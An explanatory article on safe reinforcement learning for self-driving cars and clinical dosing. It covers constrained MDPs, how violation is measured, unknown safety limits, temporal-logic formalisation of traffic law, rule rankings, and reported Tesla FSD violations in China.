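# Safe reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and clinical dosing: unknown safety limits and how constraints are specified

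## The parts of a safety constraint and which of them can be unknown

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step, the system observes a situation, called the state, and takes an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and the action leads to a new state. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each state, and the system learns by changing its policy to collect as much reward as possible. For a self-driving car, the state might be the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, the action might be a change in steering or speed, and the reward might measure progress toward the destination. For a dosing system, the state might be a patient's vital signs and laboratory values, the action might be the next dose, and the reward might measure improvement in the patient's condition.

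Safe reinforcement learning adds a requirement that the policy keep some measure of harm within bounds. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) applies that requirement to training as well as deployment. It matters during training because a system that learns which doses are too high by giving them hurts patients in the process.

The simplest learning problem of this sort is the multi-armed bandit, which has no changing state. The learner repeatedly chooses among the same few options, whose average payoffs are unknown at the start. In *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020) model an early drug trial as a bandit whose options are K dose levels. Dose k helps a patient with probability qₖ and harms a patient with probability pₖ. Both probabilities are unknown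 at the start, and the results from earlier patients guide the choice of dose for the next one.

### The constrained Markov decision process

On the road, and in treatment that goes on for days, each action changes the situation in which the next choice arises. The standard model of safety in that setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever path led there. Besides the reward r, each step produces a second number c, which records harm. For an episode of n steps (one trip, say, or one course of treatment) and a policy π, the problem is:

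maximise R(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ]

subject to C(π) = E[c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ] ≤ d

E is the average over all the ways an episode could go under the policy, and d is the largest expected total harm the policy may cause. Models without a fixed end multiply later rewards and harms by a discount factor below one to keep the sums finite. A problem can have several harm signals, each with its own limit. Some papers reverse the constraint, so that the signal counts something good, such as safe behaviour, and its expected total must be at least d.

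Kushwaha and colleagues point out that subtracting weighted harm from reward requires tuning the weight and does not guarantee that the policy stays within the limit. The usual solution method also uses a weight, but adjusts it as the algorithm runs, raising it when C(π) is above d and lowering it when C(π) is below d. Each adjustment therefore requires a value for d. Recent theory mostly assumes that this value is given. For instance, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the CMDP with a "predefined safety threshold".

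### Harm signal, adding-up, limit and safe set

The condition C(π) ≤ d has several parts, and any of them can be missing while the others are in place. The harm signal, called the cost in the technical literature, is the quantity chosen for recording at each step, such as a collision, a metre driven over a lane marking or a severe side effect. Another part is the method for combining these numbers over one step, one episode or a whole population, either on average or with a stated probability. The limit, d, is the number the result may not exceed.

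The safe set contains the actions, doses or policies that actually stay within the limit. A committee can choose the limit, such as toxicity in 30% of patients, but it can't choose the safe set, because whether a 40-milligram dose stays below that limit depends on the drug. Kushwaha and colleagues assume that at least one policy meets the constraints, but the safe set can be empty, as it is when a drug is too toxic at every available dose.

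There are many ways of adding up. The table draws on those listed by Kushwaha and colleagues and in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022). The examples are illustrative.

| What has to stay within the limit | Driving | Dosing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm at every single step | The gap to the car ahead never falls below a set distance | No single dose exceeds a maximum |
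| Expected total per episode | Average number of rule breaches per trip | Average number of side effects per course of treatment |
| Probability of a failure | Chance of a crash | Chance that the patient dies or becomes critically ill |
| Total harm, with high probability | Time spent too close to other cars, on 99 trips out of 100 | Total toxicity, in 99 courses of treatment out of 100 |
| Average over the worst cases | Harm on the worst 1% of trips | Harm in the worst 1% of courses |

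The strictest constraint on the total requires it to stay under the limit with probability one. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi et al., 2024) treats this as a separate problem. Limits on every step appear mostly where even one breach is unacceptable, and *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives planetary exploration and healthcare as examples.

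*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, given a suitable harm signal, a limit on expected total harm can imply a limit on the probability of leaving the safe states, but that the two limits are not equivalent. For example, suppose each step outside the safe states counts as one unit of harm. If the expected total is at most 0.01, the probability of ever leaving the safe states is at most 1%. The converse does not hold. A policy that leaves the safe states in 1% of episodes and stays outside for 100 steps each time meets the 1% limit, but its expected total harm is 1, which is 100 times the limit of 0.01.

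The difference also affects how optimal policies behave. In a simple simulated problem, *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares the best policy under a limit on expected damage with the best policy under a limit that holds with probability one. Under the probability-one limit of five units, every episode ended with exactly five units of damage, while under the limit on expected damage, the damage varied widely between episodes.

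Suppose a trial allows severe side effects in at most 30% of its patients. Half of the patients receive a dose at which 10% have severe side effects, and the other half receive a dose at which 50% do. The average rate is 30%, so the trial meets its limit even though half of the patients received a dose with a rate well above it.

An average limit can favour such a split. Suppose the weak dose helps 20% of patients, the strong dose helps 60%, and a dose in between, with toxicity of exactly 30%, helps 35%. Splitting the patients evenly between weak and strong helps 40%, so an algorithm that maximises expected benefit under this constraint will choose the split over giving everybody the middle dose. More generally, Altman's theory, as Kushwaha and colleagues summarise it, allows optimal policies to pick actions at random, because a mixture can meet the limits exactly when no single fixed choice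 does.

Shen and colleagues set a stricter condition, which requires the share of patients who actually suffer toxicity to stay at or below the limit with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number such as 0.05. This excludes the even split, because a trial whose expected share equals the limit will often exceed it by chance, but it still allows a milder imbalance. If 30 of 40 patients receive the 10% dose and 10 receive the 50% dose, the expected number of toxicities is eight, and the chance of more than twelve, which is 30% of 40, is about 3%. The trial meets the condition even though ten people have received a dose that harms half of those who take it. Shen and colleagues also mention a measure that would count these ten, the expected share of patients who receive a dose whose toxicity rate is above the limit. It is 25% in this trial and 50% in the even split.

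### Regret and violation

A system that is still learning changes its policy from one episode to the next, which adds another average to consider. Two running totals describe its progress.

Regret is the reward lost during learning. It is the difference between the expected reward of the best permitted policy and that of the policy in use, summed over all episodes. In Shen and colleagues' trial, regret is the expected number of additional patients treatment would have helped if everyone had received the best safe dose from the start.

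Constraint violation is the excess over the limit, and it comes in a weak and a strong form. With πₖ for the policy in episode k:

weak violation = sum over all episodes of (C(πₖ) − d)

strong violation = sum over all episodes of max(0, C(πₖ) − d)

In the weak form, a cautious episode adds a negative number to the total, which offsets an earlier breach. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, called this "error cancellations". If the limit is 10 and the expected harm alternates between 14 and 6, the weak violation after 100 episodes is zero, while the strong violation, which counts only the breaches, is 200.

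Regret can cancel in the same way, because a policy that breaks the limit may collect more reward than the best permitted one. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, note that a learner could therefore score zero on both weak measures while being unsafe in every second episode. They attribute the problem to the algorithms as well as the measures. Methods that adjust a penalty for harm tend to oscillate around the best solution, so the average of their policies is good, but the policy in use at any given moment may not be. In their example, driving overly safely in one episode does not make up for crashing the vehicle into a wall in the previous one. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, make the same point about automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible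 harm.

Theorems in this field usually bound how fast the totals grow. If violation grows with the square root of the number of episodes, then, leaving constants aside, the total is 10 units after 100 episodes and 100 units after 10,000. The average per episode falls from 0.1 to 0.01, though the total keeps rising. When the strong total is bounded this way, most episodes must eventually be safe or nearly so. A bound on the weak total doesn't guarantee this, which is why *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) considers the strong measures much more reasonable, though harder to achieve. Stricter work accepts lost reward during learning but allows no violation in any episode, which *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes as the crux of safe exploration.

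The strong measure still averages over the possible outcomes of an episode, because C(π) is an expectation. A policy with zero strong violation can therefore cause far more harm than d on a single trip or to a single patient.

### Four kinds of ignorance

So far we have assumed that every part of the constraint is known. In practice, a learning system on an unfamiliar road or in a first trial of a drug may lack any of these parts, and the remedy depends on which are missing.

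The rule itself may be unknown. Most of the United States allows drivers to turn right at a red light after stopping, but most of Europe does not, so a policy trained only on American roads will not have learned the prohibition. Similarly, a dosing system trained on hospital records may not learn that two drugs should not be combined if the clinicians there never combined them and the records don't explain why. More driving or dosing would reveal the rule only if the system broke it. Otherwise, someone has to supply the rule, or the system has to infer it from people who already follow it. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) uses inference, fitting the missing constraint functions to recorded expert behaviour.

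Sometimes the rule is clear but the harm signal is missing or late. A cyclist may swerve because a car passed too close, while the car's log shows an uneventful overtaking. In dose trials, the signal takes time to arrive. Shen and colleagues explain that investigators typically record whether a patient had a dose-limiting toxicity, a side effect severe enough to count against raising the dose, within a fixed window after giving the drug. If the next patient arrives before the window closes, investigators have to choose a dose without the latest result. The remedy in such cases is to measure harm better or wait longer for the result.

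In other cases, nobody has decided what level is acceptable, such as how many injuries per million kilometres a driverless taxi service may cause, or what share of patients may suffer a severe side effect from a new drug for a mild condition. Data on how often human drivers injure people or how toxic the existing treatment is can inform these choices, but people still have to make them. The acceptable level also depends on context. Shen and colleagues observe that patients in early cancer trials have often exhausted every other treatment and hope to benefit from the trial, and a level that seems tolerable for them may be indefensible for healthy volunteers.

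Finally, the level may be set without anyone knowing which actions meet it. An operator may require the chance of a collision on a trip to stay below some figure without knowing which speeds are slow enough on a wet road with worn tyres. A trial may accept toxicity in up to 30% of patients without knowing which doses stay within that limit. Research on safe exploration usually studies this case, in which the limit is known but the safe set is not. The safe set can be estimated by careful experiment, which means acting, observing any harm and updating the estimate.

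Several parts of a safety constraint can be unknown at once. For example, when a car crosses a border in heavy rain, both the local rule and the car's braking distance may be unknown.

### Unknown limit or unknown safe set

Papers do not always separate these cases. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, Zuo and He (2025) aim to remove the assumption that d is known in advance. Their motivating examples are vehicles that travel to countries with different traffic laws, bad weather that blurs the requirements for avoiding collisions, and dose allocation in clinical trials. "For a new drug, safety thresholds are certainly unknown," they write, citing Shen and colleagues.

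Shen and colleagues, however, fix the threshold at a "pre-determined target toxicity probability" θ. They order the doses by toxicity so that the first M lie below θ and the rest above it. M, the number of safe doses, is unknown. The cited trial therefore has a known limit and an unknown safe set, whereas in the paper that cites it, the limit itself is unknown.

Zuo and He's wording is defensible if the harm signal is defined differently, so part of the disagreement is about labels. If the signal is the dose in milligrams rather than side effects, the limit is the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose whose toxicity stays within the target, which is unknown for a new drug. Similarly, for driving in rain, the tolerated collision risk may be fixed while the following distance that achieves it is not.

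The two settings do differ in what the learner observes. In Zuo and He's model, each step gives the learner a reading of the harm signal and a reading of the limit itself, which is a random draw whose average is the true limit. Their algorithm, SPOT, estimates the limit from these readings. Zuo and colleagues formally distinguish this from a standard CMDP, where the threshold is a constant known to the learner rather than one it sees only through samples. A dose trial produces no samples of the limit, because each patient's outcome measures harm at one dose. If 300 of 1,000 patients suffer a severe side effect, investigators know the toxicity of that dose quite precisely but have learned nothing about whether 30% is acceptable. Expressing the limit in milligrams does not change this, since the outcomes still measure toxicity at the doses given, and investigators have to infer the tolerated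 dose from them.

Averaging noisy samples of a limit is a better fit for some driving constraints. A camera that reads speed signs through fog produces something like noisy samples of the speed limit, so averaging them makes sense. Averaging doesn't suit the rule on who gives way at an unmarked junction, because that rule isn't observed as noisy measurements of a correct number.

Uncertainty about the toxicity estimate and uncertainty about the limit also affect a decision separately. Suppose a trial estimates the toxicity of a dose at 20%, give or take eight percentage points. If the limit is known to be 30%, a cautious investigator can allow the dose, because even the upper estimate of 28% is below it. If the limit is itself uncertain, at 30% give or take five points, it could be as low as 25%, and the cautious investigator would reject the dose. Treating more patients would narrow the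 uncertainty in the toxicity estimate, but not the uncertainty in the limit, which would require information about the limit itself.

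## How traffic law is turned into constraints

Much of the information about safety limits for driving comes from traffic law, which legislators write for people rather than machines. Section 4(1) of the German road code, the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO), requires a driver following another vehicle to keep enough distance to stop safely if that vehicle brakes suddenly. Article 13(5) of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty on which many countries base their traffic laws, contains a similar duty. Neither provision gives a distance in metres.

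A car's software needs a test it can apply to measured positions and speeds. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, wrote such tests for German motorways. They used the legal provisions, court decisions and legal commentary to restate each rule in precise everyday language that lawyers could check. The restated distance rule requires a gap large enough to avoid a collision even if one or more vehicles ahead stop suddenly. It also gives a driver a set time to restore the gap after another car cuts in.

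### From the legal text to a formula

The next step is to define predicates, which are statements about the traffic scene that are either true or false at a given moment. The distance rule needs four:

- same_lane: the two vehicles touch at least one lane in common, so a vehicle straddling a line is in both lanes.
- in_front: the other vehicle's rear bumper is ahead of the car's front bumper.
- cut_in: the other vehicle touches more than one lane, including the car's, and points towards the car's lane.
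- safe_distance: the gap is larger than a minimum calculated from both speeds, both vehicles' braking strength and a reaction time.

Ordinary logic can combine these predicates with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", but it cannot express order or duration. Temporal logic adds operators for both. These operators apply to a recorded drive, represented as a sequence of time steps, with each predicate true or false at each step.

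| Operator | True at a given step if | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| G φ (always) | φ is true at this step and all later ones | The car stays under the speed limit |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true at this step or a later one | The car leaves the junction |
| X φ (next) | φ is true at the next step | The stop line is behind the car one step later |
| φ U ψ (until) | φ stays true until ψ becomes true | The car waits until the light is green |
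| P φ (previous) | φ was true at the step before | The car was in the other lane a step ago |
| O φ (once) | φ was true at this step or an earlier one | The driver has signalled |

Linear temporal logic uses such operators without a clock. Maierhofer and colleagues chose metric temporal logic, which attaches time intervals to them, so that O[0, 3 s] φ means that φ was true at some point in the last three seconds. With shortened names, their distance rule is:

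G( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s](cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in)) ⇒ safe_distance )

The symbols ∧, ¬ and ⇒ mean "and", "not" and "if … then". The part cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in) is true only at the step where a cut-in begins, because the other vehicle is cutting in but was not a step earlier. The formula therefore requires a safe gap at every step where another vehicle is ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle began cutting in during the last three seconds.

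Suppose a car cuts in at second 10 and leaves a gap of 12 metres where the minimum is 20. For the next three seconds the rule's "if" part is false, which makes the whole "if … then" statement true in logic, so the short gap doesn't break the rule. If the gap is still only 17 metres after second 13, the driver has broken it. The operator G requires the statement to be true at every step, so one violation fails the whole drive.

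Some predicates raise legal questions. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) notes that neither the StVO nor the Vienna Convention defines overtaking. An earlier formalisation defined it as changing lane, passing a vehicle and returning to the original lane. Under that definition, the German ban on overtaking on the right would not apply to a driver who stays in the right-hand lane and passes a slower car in the left-hand lane. German courts, however, count passing alone as overtaking, and the paper adopts their definition. Its formula forbids a sequence in which the car is behind another vehicle, then to its right, then in front of it.

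### How often human drivers break the formulas

Maierhofer and colleagues ran their formulas on highD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They checked more than 2,500 vehicles, each for several seconds.

| Rule | Share of vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.9% |
| Speed limits | 77.9% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.9% |
| Not driving faster than traffic to the left | 99.2% |
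| Not impeding the traffic flow | 99.8% |
| No stopping; no U-turns or reversing; keeping an emergency lane clear | 100% each |
| All of these rules | 36.6% |

The shares of vehicles that broke each rule add up to about 65%, and 63% of vehicles broke at least one, so very few broke more than one. This is possibly because drivers who follow too closely are often in dense traffic, where speeding is difficult. The 100% results show that the formulas raised no false alarms, but they show little about drivers because the recordings contained no situations that would test those rules.

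Esterle and colleagues checked recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China against formulas that express German traffic law. About 1% of vehicles in the German scene and more than 2% in the Chinese one broke the "zipper" rule, which requires vehicles to merge alternately where a lane ends. Drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. Because the rules are German, a violation in the Chinese recording may have been legal there.

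The results also depend on how violations are counted. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left too little distance to the vehicle behind. But the rule applies only at the instant of the lane change, so these violations make up almost none of the total driving time. The 8% for following distance is also a share of time, so it can't be compared with Maierhofer and colleagues' 37%, which is the share of vehicles that broke the distance rule at least once.

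The constraints also depend on assumptions inside the predicates, such as the driver's reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues set it to 0.3 seconds, while Esterle and colleagues set it to one second. For two cars both travelling at 108 km/h, Maierhofer and colleagues' formula requires a gap of about 11 metres, but the same formula with a one-second reaction time requires about 32 metres. Esterle and colleagues found many more violations than an earlier check of the same rule, which they attribute to including a reaction time.

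A high violation rate can therefore mean that drivers are careless or that the formula is wrong. Esterle and colleagues used the recordings partly to find errors in their predicates, and they would treat a violation rate near 100% as a probable sign of a faulty formula.

### Measuring how narrowly a driver kept a rule

A yes/no verdict is the same for a driver who was half a metre short of the required gap and one who was 20 metres short. Signal temporal logic, which works with measured quantities such as distances and speeds, can replace the verdict with a number that is positive if the driver kept the rule and negative if the driver broke it. The number's size is the margin by which the driver kept or broke it.

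The calculation starts with the simplest statements. The number for "the gap is at least the required distance" is the gap minus the required distance. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two numbers, because a combined requirement is only as secure as its weaker part, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest number over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. "If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so its number is the larger of B's number and A's number with the sign reversed.

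Suppose a driver's gap minus the required distance is 12, 5, −3 and 4 metres at four successive moments. The smallest margin is −3, so the driver broke the rule by three metres. Another driver, with margins of 12, 5, 0.5 and 4 metres, kept it by half a metre. In a constrained Markov decision process, the yes/no version of the rule gives a harm signal of one for each step at which the driver breaks it, while the graded version can record how many metres too short the gap was. The graded signal is more useful for training a policy because it shows whether a change in behaviour brings the car closer to compliance.

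The graded number has weaknesses. "Always" keeps only the worst moment, so being three metres short for an instant scores the same as being three metres short for a minute. When a rule combines different quantities, "and" compares numbers in different units. If a driver has a margin of two metres on distance and five km/h on speed, "and" returns two, the smaller number, but the comparison is meaningless until someone decides how many km/h should count as equal to one metre.

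The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes another use for graded values. Gressenbuch and Althoff gave them to a neural network that predicts whether another driver is about to break a rule. For example, if a car approaches a stop line too fast, its margin shrinks before it has done anything illegal.

### What language models can draft

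According to the same survey, most research still covers only part of a traffic code, such as motorway driving or basic junctions. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) extended the German work to junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither. Writing each formula by hand takes expertise in both law and logic, and every change in the law may require new formulas. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to write first drafts.

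In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) tested how well language models translate traffic rules into logical formulas, using 50 rules taken mainly from the StVO and the Vienna Convention. They gave each model a list of permitted predicates and two worked examples. GPT-4 translated 72.9% of the rules correctly when the examples included step-by-step reasoning and 43.8% when they didn't. Its formulas were always grammatical. Across the models, the most common mistakes were wrong logical connectives, followed by wrong predicates. For instance, a rule that applies "at roundabouts and crossroads" needs "or" in the formula, because a car is never at both at once.

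Before the test, the researchers had replaced some vague phrases with concrete ones. The StVO requires drivers to travel at a speed that keeps the vehicle under constant control, and the researchers give "speed less than max_speed_limit" as an example of a suitable replacement. But a car on ice can slide off the road well below the speed limit. The 72.9% therefore measures translation after people had made some of the hardest decisions about what the law means.

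A more recent test kept the vague wording. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, used 20 rules that German courts had derived from one road marking, the solid white line. They asked GPT-4.1 to identify who must do what, describe the scene, including unstated facts, and then write the rule in Prolog, a programming language for logical reasoning. This method got 15 of the 20 rules right, compared with 12 and 11 for two simpler methods. With only 20 rules, the difference could be due to chance.

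The model often turned vague terms into named predicates, such as safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle), without specifying what distance is safe. It also made errors because Prolog lacks temporal operators, and tended to turn rules such as "Stop until the light turns green" into permanent prohibitions.

Newer language models have since overtaken the ones used in both tests, so accuracy today is probably higher. But if a provision contains no number, even a perfect translation won't supply one. Manas, Keser and Knoll expect that a person will still have to check translations of entire legal texts.

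### Vague terms and exceptions

Much of the vagueness in traffic law is deliberate. Zin and colleagues note that legislators use terms such as "due care" to keep a rule flexible across situations. Vague rules are also practical, according to Maierhofer and colleagues, because courts have to judge cases with incomplete evidence. For example, a court may never learn the exact gap between two cars before a crash. An automated car records this gap, which they give as one reason to write more precise rules for such cars.

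Vague terms in traffic law leave different parts of a constraint undefined. For "sufficient distance", the distance can be measured and only the limit is unknown. "Dense traffic" leaves it unclear when a rule applies. The StVO lets drivers pass on the right in dense traffic, and Esterle and colleagues, finding no official figure that an automated car could use, defined it as at least eight vehicles within 20 metres. A duty to be careful is harder to formalise because it does not specify what to measure as the harm signal. Depending on the situation, care might mean driving slowly, leaving space or being ready to brake.

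Court decisions can supply some of the numbers. The StVO allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed, and German courts have set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used the lorry figure. Numbers can also come from how people drive and how police enforce the law. Manas, Keser and Knoll describe a system by Yu and colleagues that sets thresholds from large recordings of human driving, and another by McLachlan and colleagues that tolerates speeds 5% above the limit to match police enforcement.

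A threshold based on ordinary driving could allow automated vehicles to tailgate, because more than a third of the vehicles in Maierhofer and colleagues' recordings broke the distance rule. The formula for that rule may also be stricter than a court would be, but recordings of how people drive can't show whether it is.

Exceptions are easier to formalise when the law lists them. Esterle and colleagues add the negation of each one to the "if" part of the formula. Their ban on passing on the right applies only if the car is in neither an acceleration lane nor a lane that branches off, the traffic is not dense, and the road is a motorway or outside a built-up area.

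The rules collected by Zin and colleagues show how long such a list can become. A driver may not cross a solid white line to pass a car waiting to turn left, or to identify someone who has committed a harmless offence. Properly stowed cargo may overhang the line if keeping it inside the line would endanger traffic on the right and the overhang does not endanger oncoming traffic. Another rule allows drivers to cross the line "only in exceptional cases" but does not list them.

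An exception can also contain a vague term. Manas, Keser and Knoll describe a system by Manas and Paschke that stores exceptions in layers above the basic rules, so that a monitor can report a violation as justified. One layer allows a car to cross a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle "if done with caution", so the formula needs a definition of caution.

### Ranking rules that conflict

Two rules can also conflict when neither is an exception to the other. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way over traffic joining it, while the zipper rule obliges drivers to let others in where a lane ends. Esterle and colleagues point out that these rules contradict each other because the StVO doesn't make the zipper rule an exception to the right of way, and courts often divide the blame after a crash. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*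 (2022) suggests running formal versions of the rules side by side to find such conflicts in advance.

A car still has to act when traffic rules conflict. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule is a function that assigns a number to a possible course of events, with zero for full compliance and larger numbers for worse violations. A speed rule, for example, could return the number of seconds spent above 45 km/h. A rulebook is a set of such rules with a ranking, which may be incomplete.

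The ranking of the rules determines which of two paths is better. Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that y breaks more badly than x.

One of Censi and colleagues' examples involves an obstacle in the lane. Suppose that it is a broken-down car and that the lane boundary is a solid line, with nothing coming the other way. The car has four possible paths:

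| Path | Blocked? | Crosses the line? | Too close to the broken-down car? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay in the lane and stop | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c: cross the line | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d: cross the line on a wider path | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Censi and colleagues rank "do not get blocked" at the top and "keep the path short" at the bottom. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, initially unranked relative to each other. Path a ranks below all the others because it is the only one that breaks the top rule. Path c ranks above d because it is shorter and they are otherwise the same. Path b is neither better nor worse than c, since b breaks the clearance rule, c breaks the lane rule, and neither rule has priority over the other.

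Path b is best if lane keeping ranks above clearance, so the car squeezes past, but reversing the order makes c the best and the car crosses the line. Censi and colleagues tried both rankings in the planning software for their research car, a Renault Zoe, and the planned paths differed in this way.

Oncoming traffic requires adding a rule against collisions at the top of the ranking. If c and d would cause a crash, the ranking selects b even when clearance outranks lane keeping, because a is still blocked and avoiding a blockage outranks clearance. A sensible driver would wait for the oncoming car to pass and then cross the line. The rulebook will also choose this if clearance outranks lane keeping and the planner includes it among the possible paths.

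A strict ranking also rules out trade-offs. If clearance comes first, the car may cross the line by any amount to gain the last centimetre of it. Censi and colleagues therefore allow rules of equal rank to be combined as a weighted sum, which brings back the problem of choosing weights. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) puts rules in groups of equal priority and ranks all the groups, so that any two rules can be compared. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the method to paths with uncertain outcomes.

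A constrained Markov decision process has no solution if every policy exceeds the limit, whereas a rulebook still ranks the available paths. Censi and colleagues designed rulebooks this way because a car that can't avoid a crash still has to choose the least harmful one. The drawback is that the ranking contains no limit, so it identifies the best available path without showing whether that path is acceptable.

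One objection to this approach is that a fixed ranking settles questions that the law leaves to judgement. For example, a car waiting to turn left blocks the lane just as a broken-down car does, so a rulebook that ranks both blockage and clearance above lane keeping would send the automated car across a solid white line to pass either one. But German courts have ruled that drivers must not cross the line to pass a car waiting to turn left. Engineers could fix this by counting only vehicles that will not move again as blockages, but then they would be anticipating one court decision after another.

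Traffic law already contains rankings. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) finds several in the British rules, where a police officer's directions override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. The British rules also separate what drivers "must" do, which has legal force, from what they "should" do, which does not.

Censi and colleagues agree that engineers should not decide the most important priorities. They argue that national or global regulations, developed after an informed public debate, should set the rankings that concern safety and liability, and that manufacturers should be free to settle the rest. They estimate that fully covering the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. Apart from putting human safety at the top, they consider the order of these groups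 open to discussion.

This better answers who should decide than whether anyone should decide in advance. A court can consider afterwards whether crossing the line was justified, knowing all the circumstances. But a car's software has to choose a path at the time, so if regulators don't set a priority, the manufacturer does, either as an explicit ranking or as a weight in the planning software.

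## Driving where the traffic rules are unfamiliar

A formula that correctly states German traffic law may be wrong in another country. At some borders, cars switch to the other side of the road, which changes the direction from which traffic arrives at junctions. Smaller differences can appear within one country. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of turning right at a red light, which drivers may do in San Francisco but in New York City only where a sign allows it. Some rules also depend on the time of day, and a Chinese bus lane may be open to cars only at certain hours.

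Driving customs also differ between countries. In Britain, a driver who flashes the headlights often means "you go first", although the Highway Code, the official guide to the rules, tells drivers to flash only to let others know they are there. On a German motorway, a flash from behind usually means that the driver wants to overtake.

A car may break a local rule because nobody has put the rule into its software, even though the government has published it. This is the easiest gap to close. A car may also break a rule that is in its software because it misidentifies part of the scene, such as by classifying a bicycle lane as a turning lane. A better copy of the law doesn't help in that case, because the harm signal stays at zero while the car drives down the bicycle lane. Local driving customs are often unwritten, so the software has to learn them from local drivers or do without them.

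### Tesla's driver assistance in China

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes on motorways and city streets. It is a Level 2 system on the scale of SAE International, an engineers' association, so a human driver has to watch the road at all times and remains responsible for the car.

In January 2025, a month before FSD's city-street features reached China, Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk told investors that bus lanes were one of the biggest challenges there. The car has to read the sign and know the time of day, he said, and entering at the wrong hour brings an automatic ticket (transcript in Fortune, 2025). *Elon Musk's dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China* (Hetzner, 2025) also quotes him as saying that China did not let Tesla send training video abroad and that the US government did not let it train in China. Tesla therefore trained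 on videos of Chinese streets from the internet and on bus lanes in a simulator.

A neural network can learn from internet videos what Chinese signs and markings look like. The videos are less useful for learning what is forbidden, since a clip of a car in a bus lane rarely shows whether the driver later got a ticket.

Tesla released the features on 25 February 2025, according to Automotive World. The next day Chen Zhen, a Chinese car blogger, posted a video of a night drive in Beijing that led to seven fines. The violations listed in Shine's *One night in Beijing* are driving in bicycle lanes, crossing solid lines and going straight ahead from turning lanes. At one junction, where a police car was waiting, the car treated a bicycle lane as a right-turn lane, according to Carscoops. Chen pointed out that he was liable for the violations because FSD is a Level 2 system.

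The car misread the bicycle lane. It probably misread the turning lanes too, because American drivers also have to follow the arrows on the road. The solid lines are harder to explain. American federal guidance on road markings uses a single solid white line to discourage crossing and a double one to forbid it, so a network that had learned from American drivers might treat a Chinese solid line too lightly. The car also may not have seen the line in the dark. The video doesn't show which explanation is right.

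Dongchedi, a Chinese car-review platform, compared FSD with two domestic systems. Shine gives these results:

| Car | Times the driver intervened | Traffic violations |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model Y | 24 | 34 |
| AITO M9 | 12 | 14 |
| Li Auto L7 | 9 | 14 |

Tesla's car committed the most violations even though its driver intervened most often. Frequent interventions can't explain that result, because a nervous driver who takes over before the car breaks a rule can make the system look more law-abiding. However, the comparison involved only one car of each make, and Shine does not give the length of the route or the number of runs. The two domestic systems still committed 14 violations each, despite having been developed for Chinese roads.

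It isn't known whether reinforcement learning played any part in these errors. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier for European regulators, describes FSD's core as a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving, and presents obedience to traffic rules as an "emergent" result of that learning. On the January 2025 call, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, mentioned reinforcement learning objectives among the things Tesla would scale up for version 14. The 2026 release notes for version 14.3, which Electrek reproduces, mention an upgraded reinforcement learning stage in training. But none of these statements concerns the software Tesla released in China in February 2025.

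According to the same release notes, quoted in TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update*, Tesla improved the handling of traffic lights by training on hard examples from its fleet, and the handling of small animals partly by adding "rewards for better proactive safety". The second is a change to the reward, and the notes do not mention a separate limit on harm.

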